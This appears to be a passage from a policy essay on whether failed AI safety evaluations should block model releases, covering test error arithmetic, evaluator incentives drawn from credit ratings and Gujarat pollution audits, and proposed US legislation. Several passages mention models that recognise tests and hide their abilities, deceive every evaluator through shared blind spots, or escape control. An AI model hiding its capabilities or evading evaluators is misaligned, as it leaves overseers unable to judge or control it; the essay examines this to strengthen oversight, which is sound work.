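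For a catastrophe, L/D might be 100 or more. The calculation then favours withholding the model whether it passes or fails, but reversing that decision takes much less evidence after a pass. At L/D = 100, releasing a model that passed would require independent evidence about 2.4 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, which a careful review of the safeguards might provide. After a fail, the evidence would have to be about 178 times as likely for a safe model, and it is hard to think of a realistic source for it. For very large losses, a fail may therefore deserve to be decisive, while a pass should only allow the inquiry to continue.

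### A developer that bears 5% of the loss

Whoever decides on the release may not bear all of these costs. Suppose releasing a safe model brings a benefit of $1 billion and releasing an unsafe one causes a loss of $10 billion, so L/D is 10. The developer receives the whole benefit but pays only 5% of the loss, or $500 million, perhaps because it would go bankrupt before paying more.

After the model fails the test, the developer expects to gain 0.36 × $1 billion = $360 million from releasing it and to lose 0.64 × $500 million = $320 million. The expected net gain is $40 million, so the developer releases the model. The expected loss for society as a whole is $6.4 billion. The developer already understands and believes the test result, so a clearer report from an equally accurate test would not change its decision.

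The developer would keep releasing failed models until L/D exceeded 11.25, which is 0.5625 divided by 5%. This result depends on the developer keeping the whole benefit. If customers received half of it, the developer would gain only $180 million and would stop releasing failed models. But a developer in a close race with competitors may gain more from releasing a model than society does.

### What changes if the test is better or worse?

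The next table changes one assumption of the invented example at a time.

| Assumption | After a fail, stop if L/D is above | After a pass, release if L/D is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.56 | 42.75 |
| The test passes 50 of the 100 unsafe models | 0.90 | 17.1 |
| The test passes only 5 of the 100 unsafe models | 0.47 | 171 |
| The test fails 180 of the 900 safe models | 2.25 | 36 |
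| Only 10 of the 1,000 models are unsafe, with the original error rates | 6.19 | 470 |

If a test misses more unsafe models, a pass becomes much less useful, but the case for stopping a release after a fail hardly changes. Small token budgets, models that recognize the test, and new tools mainly cause evaluations to miss unsafe models rather than fail safe ones. The known faults of AI evaluations are therefore a stronger argument against making passes binding than against making fails binding.

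The last row supports the strongest argument against making a fail binding. If unsafe models are rare, about 86% of the models that fail are safe, even though the test is just as accurate. Two people who agree on a test's accuracy can still disagree about whether a fail should stop a release if one thinks 10% of frontier models are unsafe and the other thinks 1%.

When the possible loss is very large, a pass can decide a release only if the test very rarely passes an unsafe model. At L/D = 1,000, with the other original assumptions unchanged, the test would have to pass fewer than one of the 100 unsafe models. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, evaluators would have to run the test on about 350 unsafe models and catch every one. Evaluators can build artificial cases for practice, as AISI did to compare ten methods for detecting models that hide their abilities. But success with artificial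 cases may not carry over to a real model that hides its abilities differently.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example's most important omission is everything else the decision-maker knows. At L/D = 10, a fail on its own is a good reason to stop. But suppose the regulator also has results from a long trial with trusted users that are 20 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the trial and the test err independently, the odds fall from 80 unsafe models for every 45 safe ones to 4 for every 45. The regulator should then allow the release, but a rule that made the fail conclusive would prevent it.

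Other evidence can also overturn a pass. If the regulator learns of internal incidents that are 5 times as likely with an unsafe model, the odds rise from 20 unsafe models for every 855 safe ones to 100 for every 855. Stopping the release is then right at L/D = 10, although the pass alone would have justified going ahead. Treating the evaluation result as conclusive makes sense only if such evidence is rare or the decision-maker is likely to misuse it. A developer that bears 5% of the loss, for example, has an incentive to give its own favourable evidence too much weight.

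The example also treats each model as either safe or unsafe, and each decision as final. In practice, a developer can release a model to a few users first, or repair it after a fail and ask for another test. A false fail then delays the release, and the loss from that delay may be much smaller than D, which strengthens the case for stopping.

However, repeated tests give an unsafe model more chances to pass. If it has a 20% chance of passing each time and the results are independent, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is almost 49%. If a regulator sees only the eventual pass, the L/D below which it should rely on that pass alone falls from 42.75 to about 18. The same would happen if the developer took an unchanged model to three evaluators and reported only the best result.

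## What happens to evaluators when their verdict becomes decisive?

A test that passes 20 of 100 unsafe models may pass more of them once a law makes its result decisive, even if the questions and scoring rules stay the same. The developers who pay for the test and the laboratories that run it then have more to gain from a lenient result.

Suppose Alder's laboratory finds 9 helpful answers where the limit is 2. If the finding is only information, Alder faces some bad publicity. If a fail blocks the release, Alder could lose a year of revenue, so a report of 2 becomes very valuable to it. The laboratory is then selling permission as well as information, and while wrong information has little value, permission is worth the same to Alder whether or not the report is accurate.

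A laboratory that cared only about money would be lenient if

F > q × R,

where F is the profit from the extra business that leniency attracts, q is the probability that someone exposes the leniency, and R is the profit the laboratory would then lose. To take invented figures, if F is $5 million, R is $20 million and q is 10%, the expected penalty is only $2 million, so leniency pays. It stops paying once q rises above 25%. Making the verdict binding raises F. It can also lower R, because developers who need a pass by law may keep buying from a laboratory whose reports nobody trusts. A regulator can raise R again by threatening to withdraw the laboratory's accreditation.

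Few evaluators would plan a fraud this way. But the same incentive can affect small decisions, such as whether a borderline answer counts as helpful, or whether to spend another week on a test that has found nothing so far.

### How credit ratings became permission

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. Investors used to buy these grades in printed manuals. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) traces American regulators' reliance on ratings to the 1930s. A 1936 rule barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tied the capital that brokers had to hold to the ratings of the bonds they owned. It counted only ratings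 from agencies it recognised, initially three. By then Moody's and S&P were charging the companies whose bonds they rated instead of investors.

SEC recognition was valuable in itself. In February 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, which was already rating bonds. Kisgen and Strahan (2009), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm’s Cost of Capital?*, found that bond yields then moved in the direction Dominion's ratings implied.

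Bank rules made high ratings even more valuable. According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, a bank had to hold capital equal to 1.6% of the value of a mortgage security rated AA or better, compared with 4% for a lower-rated one. The higher rating freed $2.4 million of capital on $100 million of securities, regardless of how risky the mortgages were.

Before the 2008 crisis, typically 80% to 95% of a pool of subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) went into securities with the top rating, AAA. The three largest credit rating agencies' revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007 to more than $6 billion a year, mostly from rating complex products, according to a statement by Senator Carl Levin published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

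According to a Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007, and began mass downgrades in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 of these securities and 1,900 products built from other debts. The report found that the two agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on such investments to junk.

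The downgrades also triggered sales of securities that had lost their investment-grade status, which added to the losses. A system that relied on one or two laboratories to test AI models could fail in a similar way. If a laboratory lost its credibility, every model it had passed would come into doubt at once.

### Why Congress removed ratings from the rules

Congress passed section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 because of concerns that excessive reliance on credit ratings had worsened the financial crisis, according to ThinkAdvisor (2011). The section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 2B*, gave every federal agency a year to review its rules for references to credit ratings. Each agency then had to replace those references with a standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate.

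Congress reduced the legal effect of credit ratings from nearly conclusive, at least for capital requirements, to information only. Rating agencies can still publish ratings, and investors can still use them. But regulators have to find their own way of judging risk, as the title of Mollengarden's law review article, *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*, indicates.

Regulators were slow to remove ratings from their rules. Section 939A delayed U.S. adoption of international bank capital standards because those standards still relied on ratings, according to HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule*. In June 2023 the SEC was still replacing references to ratings in one of its rules with a standard based on credit risk models, as Lizarraga (2023), one of its commissioners, explained.

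### Did legal reliance make ratings worse?

In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris model an agency whose ratings both inform investors and determine how regulators treat them. In the model, a rule that favours highly rated securities always increases their volume, but it can make ratings either more or less informative. If the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency profits more from handing out high ratings than from paying for careful analysis.

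Behr and colleagues tested the idea on the SEC's 1975 rule. They compared corporate bonds that Moody's had rated before the rule with bonds it rated between July 1975 and December 1978, and counted defaults through the end of 1987. About 2.2% of the earlier bonds defaulted. The rate for the later bonds was 4.3 percentage points higher, and the gap was somewhat smaller between bonds with the same rating. Bonds rated Baa, the lowest investment grade, were 19.5% more likely to fall to speculative grade if Moody's had rated them after the rule. This supports the regulatory explanation, because many rules apply at that border. But the default figures show no special effect for Baa bonds.

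Bonds with lower ratings still defaulted more often than those with higher ones, so investors could still use the ratings to rank bonds by risk. But a capital rule or a release threshold depends on the rating itself, not the ranking, so inflated ratings let riskier products through.

The study compares bonds before and after a single date, so another change around that time may explain the result. For instance, S&P had started charging issuers a year earlier. Behr and colleagues used Moody's data because Moody's had made that change in 1970, and they found no similar effect when they tried false dates for the rule. But they compared bonds already on the market in May 1975 with bonds issued later, which may have been riskier in ways the ratings didn't capture.

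Competition is another possible explanation for poor ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2008) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two incumbents' ratings rose and matched market yields less closely. Behr and colleagues instead blame the market power that the SEC gave a few agencies. Both explanations can be right, because an agency has less need to be accurate when its customers are guaranteed and a reason to be generous when it must compete for issuers.

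Who pays an evaluator may matter more than whether its verdicts have legal force. Behr and colleagues cite studies that found investor-paid credit ratings more accurate than issuer-paid ones. They also cite a study of Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency whose ratings did not deteriorate after the SEC recognised it. One agency is thin evidence, but it suggests that evaluators can avoid becoming lenient when their verdicts gain legal force if the people who rely on those verdicts pay for them.

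### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) directly tested a change in auditors' incentives. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had needed a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they chose and paid themselves. A bad report could get a factory fined or closed, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification.

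The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system that ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants.
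- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The other plants kept the old system, and near the end of the second year engineers checked a sample of them too. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Auditors had put 73% of the readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

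The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better incentives, and not just better auditors, explain much of the change.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

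Duflo and colleagues introduced the four measures together, so they could not separate the effect of each. Auditors' reported readings jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The results also cover only two years, and over a longer period the auditors and the engineers who checked them might have begun to collude.

### The arithmetic of choosing an evaluator

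Auditors in Gujarat competed for plants that wanted a good report. Even if every evaluator is honest, letting developers choose among them increases the number of false passes, just as repeated tests do. The table is based on the error rates from the earlier 1,000-model example (each evaluator passes 20% of unsafe models and fails 5% of safe ones) and on the assumption that the evaluators' errors are independent.

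| Rule | Unsafe models that get through | Safe models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator tests the model | 20% | 5% |
| The developer may try three and needs one pass | 48.8% | 0.01% |
| Two of three must pass it | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must pass it | 0.8% | 14.3% |

An unsafe model passes at least one of the three tests with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, and all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. However, requiring three passes rejects a safe model with probability 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143. A majority rule passes fewer unsafe models and rejects fewer safe ones than a single evaluator does, but it costs three times as much.

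But evaluators' errors are unlikely to be independent. Evaluators may use the same public tests and give models the same small token budgets. If a model recognises tests and hides its abilities, it may deceive every evaluator.

Suppose 15 of 100 unsafe models deceive every evaluator, and each evaluator separately misses about 6% of the other 85, so that each passes 20 of the 100. If a developer may try three evaluators and needs only one pass, about 29% of unsafe models get through, compared with 48.8% if the evaluators' errors were fully independent. If all three must pass the model, 15% get through, compared with 0.8% under independence. Shared blind spots therefore somewhat reduce what a developer gains by shopping among evaluators, but greatly weaken the protection the public gets from requiring several to agree.

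Developers don't choose laboratories at random. Suppose one laboratory passes 60% of unsafe models and two others pass none. The average pass rate is 20%, but a developer that knows these records will choose the lenient laboratory, where an unsafe model has a 60% chance of passing on the first attempt. Banning second attempts would not lower that chance, but assigning laboratories at random would reduce it to 20%.

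Bond issuers may have shopped for favorable ratings before 2008. Products built from mortgage securities were more likely to be downgraded later when only one agency had rated them, as one would expect if issuers had published only the best rating on offer.

### Few laboratories that depend on a few clients

A regulator could assign evaluators to AI developers, an idea that California's November recommendations raise. The best evidence for this comes from Gujarat, but the experiment there had 42 audit firms in its first year, and frontier AI has few candidates. In an op-ed that The Korea Times republished, James and Chase Malackowski consider who could perform the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Accounting firms know how to audit against a standard but have yet to combine that with expertise in frontier models. AI laboratories have the technical knowledge, but they test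 models and don't audit compliance, and many have research relationships with developers. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company and would profit from a larger profession, but the shortage they describe is real.

With three laboratories and five developers, random assignment would soon send each laboratory back to the same developers. Constant reassignment would also waste the time laboratories spend learning how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. That saves effort, but gives the laboratory longer to become friendly with the developer.

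Evaluators would depend less on developers for income if developers paid into a common fund and the regulator paid evaluators fixed fees from it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative payment models. They also call for disclosure of financial ties and for standard terms of engagement that make it harder to shop for a lenient evaluator. The fees have to cover a proper test. Under the old system in Gujarat, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

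A common fund would not solve the problem of access. Alder could still reward a friendly laboratory with early versions of its models or a joint research project, and give a strict one only the legal minimum. A legal right of access would help more here, especially if it specified how long the laboratory gets and which versions of the model it sees. The Gujarat experiment provides little evidence on this, because an auditor measuring a chimney's emissions needs much less cooperation than one studying a model's internals.

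People also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Miles Brundage worked there before founding AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. That experience helps evaluators know where to look, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to fail its model. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. These would reduce the temptation but also shrink an already small supply of experts, and nobody has measured the effect on AI evaluations.

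Rotation, which forces a developer to change evaluators every few years, has weaker support. Gujarat's old system barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. If the developer picks the replacement, rotation gives it another chance to choose a lenient evaluator. Rotation makes more sense when the regulator assigns the next evaluator.

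### Secret tests, repeat tests and lawsuits

Developers that know the tests can train their models to do well on them. To prevent this, an evaluator can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, much as an inspector can arrive unannounced. TÜV never made an unannounced visit to PIP. Secrecy is harder with AI, because questions sent to a model on the developer's servers may end up in the developer's records. Secrecy can also be unfair. If a fail blocks a release, Alder should be able to see the 9 helpful answers and dispute them. The evaluator could show Alder the questions after the test, but would then need new ones for the next model.

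Having someone else repeat the tests guards against dishonesty and carelessness. If a government institute rechecks a random 20% of passes, a laboratory that has issued five false passes has a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. But a recheck helps only if it can detect the error. Engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but a model that hides its abilities from the first laboratory may hide them from the institute too. Rechecks should therefore use different methods as well as exact repetitions, which show whether the first laboratory reported what it found.

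Liability gives evaluators another reason to be careful, but it can also make them too cautious. Someone harmed by a model that wrongly passed has a reason to sue the evaluator, while people who would have benefited from a model that wrongly failed may never know. Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015) describes a study of corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012 by three economists at Rutgers Business School. They concluded that, after Dodd-Frank, fear of penalties made rating agencies too conservative and their ratings less accurate. Reason is a libertarian magazine and its editors would welcome such findings, but the effect is plausible. If failing verdicts are binding, such caution would keep safe models off the market. Paying evaluators for accuracy, as in Gujarat, avoids this bias if the rechecks cover fails as well as passes.

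Those who rely on liability must also make sure evaluators can't avoid it. Another section of Dodd-Frank exposed rating agencies to lawsuits as experts if an issuer included their ratings in its registration documents. The SEC then told issuers of asset-backed securities that they could leave ratings out of those documents, according to the law firm Chapman. The FRONTIER Act would go further by giving licensed verifiers almost complete immunity.

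### A verdict that nobody acts on

Making a verdict advisory reduces the incentive to corrupt it, but may also lead people to ignore it. Before the Gujarat experiment, the state regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it reviewed most reports only as a formality. Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audit requirement because the regulator didn't follow up on the reports, but they lost.

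Accurate reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over 10 times the limit. Without those penalties, better audits might not have reduced pollution.

Keeping the consequences of a verdict and supervising the evaluators is therefore a serious alternative to the approach Congress took with credit ratings. In Efing's (2013) model of bank regulation, society gains most if capital rules continue to depend on ratings and regulators discipline the agencies. This assumes that regulators can detect inflated ratings. Regulators in Gujarat could check their evaluators' reports once independent engineers had repeated the measurements. For many dangerous AI capabilities, there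 is not yet an equally reliable second measurement.

An outside verdict, if removed, also has to be replaced, and for frontier AI the obvious substitute is the developer's own testing. CDT points out that outside assessment could reduce the conflicts of interest in purely internal reviews. Making the verdict advisory also leaves some pressure on the evaluator. If Alder's largest customer will buy only a model with a clean report, Alder has a strong reason to look for a lenient laboratory, even if the result has no legal consequence.

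## Should a failed evaluation stop a release?

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published opposite answers to this question. OpenAI proposed requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to evaluate frontier models before release but giving it no power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that this check would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

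In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to airliners and wants their release "blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) describes how this could work. If an assessment found that a developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. The agency could also choose not to act, or in extreme cases seek limits on models already in use.

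A bill called the American AI Security Act comes closer to an automatic stop. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. The National Security Agency (NSA) would examine models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

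### Why bind the developer?

Advocates of regulation told AP that leaving safety to the companies creates unacceptable risk (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren cites the chipmaker Nvidia as evidence that technology executives can't police themselves, but her example concerns chip security and is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a failed test. A better reason not to leave the decision to developers is that they may gain from releasing a failed model if others bear most of the harm, as in the earlier example of a developer that pays 5% of the loss.

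This argument holds only if much of the loss still falls on other people despite lawsuits, insurance and damage to the developer's reputation, and if whoever enforces the stop takes those people's losses more seriously than the developer does. OpenAI's proposal relies on liability for severe harms, though Khan notes that it states this as a single principle and leaves the details to others. Liability can work well if the developer can pay for the damage, but it works badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. The case for making a failed evaluation binding is therefore strongest for the largest harms.

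Competition gives a developer another reason to release a failed model. Suppose Alder and a rival, Birch, both have models that failed. The table shows Alder's expected profit, after subtracting its own share of any harm, under invented figures:

| | Birch waits | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder waits | $1.0 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Alder releases | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion |

Whatever Birch does, Alder earns $200 million more by releasing than by waiting. Birch faces the same choice, so both release and earn $800 million each, although each would earn $1 billion if both waited. If a failed evaluation were binding, both would have to wait. In September, Amodei made the related argument that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Parts of his plan for slowing down need coordination across the industry and between governments,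 according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

The argument assumes the rule covers every serious competitor. It also changes if only Alder's model fails, because Birch can then release while Alder waits. Alder might still support the rule before either company knows whose model will fail. Once the rule is in force, both companies have a reason to improve their safeguards before the test.

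A developer could promise to stop a release after a failed evaluation, but it could later withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Such a promise gives rivals little reason to wait and the public little assurance. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that ten House members from both parties argued in September that voluntary self-reporting and internal evaluations were not enough. A law gives more assurance only if it is harder to change than a company policy and someone enforces it. Enforcement is uncertain when the president encourages "self-policing", as AP reports. That uncertainty matters less if a failed evaluation stops the release without an official's decision.

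Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If so, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a developer has kept its promises, and evaluators will find it harder to reach a correct verdict. Her point therefore supports outside scrutiny more clearly than it supports automatically stopping a release after a failed evaluation.

One argument for stopping a release is that some harms are permanent. If a model helps someone spread a dangerous virus, withdrawing the model won't cure the people already infected, whereas a developer can end a mistaken delay later. This argument assumes that the test can detect such dangers in advance. It is most persuasive for open-weight models, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, though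 possibly not before the damage is done. Delay can also cause permanent losses, for instance if a patient dies before a model helps researchers find a treatment. Irreversibility therefore favours a stop only when release is likely to cause more permanent harm than delay.

### Which objections survive?

Amodei concedes that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic feared that early rules would create pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, so it supported only transparency requirements. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules.

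The cost of a false fail depends mainly on how long the stop lasts. While Alder's new model is on hold, customers can still use the old one, so they lose only the improvement. If that improvement is worth $1 billion a year, a 60-day stop costs about $164 million. Gottheimer answers the charge of stifling innovation by saying his bill would help America "win the race the right way". A better answer is that the bill limits a review to 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. The objection remains strong against open-ended stops, and against any delay to a model that people urgently need, for example to repair software before criminals attack it.

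The shortage of evaluators is more worrying if each of them can block a product. Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that some experts also doubt these organisations' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private market.

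But a government with a veto could use it to favour its friends. Anthropic suggests several protections that legislators could choose from. They could require the agency to get a court's approval for each remedy, to hold equally capable models to the same standards, or to act only on listed violations and not on its own assessment of the risk. The last restriction could go too far, because the agency might have no grounds to act if its own scientists noticed a danger that the evaluator had missed. The risk of favouritism is a good reason not to give one private laboratory an unreviewable veto, which may also be unconstitutional, but it doesn't rule out a stop that a court or public body can review.

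Treating 2 helpful answers as safe and 3 as unsafe is somewhat arbitrary, but so is almost any legal limit, including a speed limit. People accept such limits if they know them in advance and the limits apply to everyone. A more serious problem is that there may be no reliable way to measure the danger. Khan notes that loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of better ones) have no agreed evaluation methods, and that OpenAI's proposal never defines "severe risk". Methods for weapons and cyber capabilities aren't settled either. This objection applies to at least two of the four dangers on Anthropic's list. For those, a numerical fail is too uncertain to be conclusive, although it could still justify a short hold while experts investigate.

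Established developers can bear the cost of a binding evaluation more easily than new ones. Khan describes audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" for a start-up that is about to become a frontier developer. The direct cost may be modest. In comments collected for NTIA's 2024 report, the US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while another group called such costs small compared with the cost of development. Anthropic's rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A $600,000 evaluation would be 0.06% of a $1 billion research budget.

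Delay may hurt a new company much more than fees do. A developer with ten products can wait two months for approval of the eleventh, but a start-up with one product may run out of money. A legislature could give first-time applicants priority or a public subsidy. It could also exempt small developers, but they can still produce dangerous models, so a generous exemption would leave a gap in protection.

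President Trump opposes measures that might hinder the AI industry because he considers it critical to global competition. A national law can cover foreign companies that sell in the country, but it can't stop people from downloading a model that a foreign developer has published. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would ban Chinese open-weight models from federal government devices, but private users could still run them.

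If people can already download an equally dangerous model, stopping Alder's release prevents little harm. If Alder's model is well ahead of the others, stopping it can give governments and software companies time to prepare. Foreign competition is therefore a good reason to review thresholds as other models catch up, but a weaker reason to have none. A law could also cover domestic open-weight models, as long as the test comes before publication.

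### Why public release may be too late

Requiring a model to pass an evaluation before public release doesn't prevent harm during training, testing or use by the developer's own staff. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during an evaluation inside OpenAI, where such a requirement would not have applied.

The American AI Security Act would require a review before a model's first release and before any release that follows substantial changes. The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, but its emergency orders would also cover development and internal use, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. But emergency orders don't replace a routine check. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would report on internal models that are substantially riskier than their public ones. It isn't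 clear whether the framework's proposed ban on "deployment" would stop employees from using a model that failed an evaluation.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* proposes an assessment before training begins, once the planned computing power exceeds a threshold, followed by periodic reviews and another assessment after any critical incident. Because the model can't be tested before it exists, failing the first assessment would mean that the developer hadn't prepared for the abilities the model was likely to acquire. Predictions of those abilities are uncertain, but acting on them can be a small burden if the developer only has to improve its security before starting.

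A gate before internal deployment could come between these two points. Alder has to run a model to test it, so the law can't require a pass before the first run. But it could require one before Alder connects the model to the internet, lets it change the company's code or assigns it to help build the next model. The test would have to examine how well Alder contains and monitors the model, because filters on the public product don't protect Alder's own network.

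Evaluators already inside the company could assess a model much faster than a new team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what it and its evaluators know about its systems. Reuters reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions, but publication alone does not stop a release. A mandatory gate would need someone with the authority to do that.

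Requiring a model to pass an evaluation before its developer can use it internally would be difficult to apply and enforce. Developers produce many intermediate versions of a model, and their safety researchers need to work with them. Testing every version would be impractical, so a rule could require a new test only after a large increase in capability or a significant change in what the model can access. The public would be unlikely to notice if a developer broke the rule, so inspectors would need reliable records of which models employees were using and for what.

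A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would intervene even earlier. According to Crowell & Moring, it would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. The pause would not depend on a failed evaluation, so better tests wouldn't resolve the objections to it.

### Six designs for a stop

Suppose Alder's laboratory reports the 9 helpful answers on day 0. Alder replies that five of them contain only textbook biology. Repairing the model would take 30 days, and so would each new test. An appeal panel can decide in 21 days and the regulator in 30. The table shows what could happen under each design, with these invented times:

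| Design | Who may release or allow release? | Earliest full release | Who must justify the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto | Nobody, until the model passes a new test | Day 60, after a repair and a retest | Alder, by passing |
| Temporary hold with fast appeal | The appeal panel | Day 21 if the panel lifts the hold; day 45 if nobody confirms it | The regulator, if it wants the hold to continue |
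| Second evaluator, with a third to break a tie | Alder, if both new evaluators pass the model | Day 30 if they test it at the same time | The evaluators, who must explain why they disagree |
| Release with published reasons | Alder | Day 0, once it has published its reasons | Alder |
| Automatic referral to a regulator | The regulator | Day 30 | The regulator, whichever way it decides |
| Restricted release | Alder, at first only to users the regulator has approved | Day 0 for approved users; day 60 for everyone else | Alder, before each expansion |

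An absolute veto is simple and leaves little room for lobbying. But if Alder is right about the textbook answers, a veto would force it to change a model that may not need changing. A temporary hold gives the public the same protection at first and lets someone examine Alder's complaint. Anthropic's framework includes a version of this, in which emergency measures lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. The main danger of a hold is that a panel with little expertise and three weeks to decide will believe the more confident side.

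More evaluators can greatly reduce false fails. In the earlier example, one evaluator passed 20% of unsafe models and failed 5% of safe ones. If a second evaluator could overturn a fail alone, the share of unsafe models that got through would rise to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. With a third evaluator to break ties, an unsafe model gets through if the first passes it or both of the others do:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 23.2%.

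The share of safe models stopped would fall to 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²), or about 0.5%. This arrangement would give almost as much protection as one evaluator, while wrongly stopping about a tenth as many safe models. The improvement would again be smaller if the evaluators tended to make the same errors.

Letting a developer release a failed model if it publishes its reasons does little to restrain a developer that profits from the release, but it suits dangers for which no reliable test exists. Referring the decision to a regulator depends heavily on what happens if the regulator doesn't answer in time. Under both OpenAI's proposal and the American AI Security Act, the developer may then release the model, so an understaffed agency would hardly restrict releases. If a missed deadline meant refusal, the same agency could keep safe models off the market indefinitely. A legislature could instead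 allow only a restricted release after a missed deadline, which would give both the agency and the developer a reason to finish the review.

Restricted release preserves some of the model's benefits, for instance by letting approved vaccine researchers use it. Saparning's scheme includes a similar option, approval with conditions such as extra record-keeping, a human veto or an earlier reassessment. Restricted release works best when the danger comes from malicious users. If the model might escape control, limiting access to trustworthy customers offers much less protection.

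The milder designs may be easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reviewed state and international rules up to June 2026 and found that the most ambitious state proposals had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. That review predates the attack on Hugging Face and the November elections, so Congress may now accept stricter rules. Lau and colleagues report that even the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

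### What would make a stop fair and workable?

Legislators or regulators would have to set the threshold, the number of requests, the computing budget and the scoring rules before the test. Otherwise, an evaluator could get the result it wanted by choosing the method. Khan notes that American agencies normally have to consult the public and give reasons before they change binding rules. This slows updates to a test, but it also makes it harder for one influential company to rewrite the test in private.

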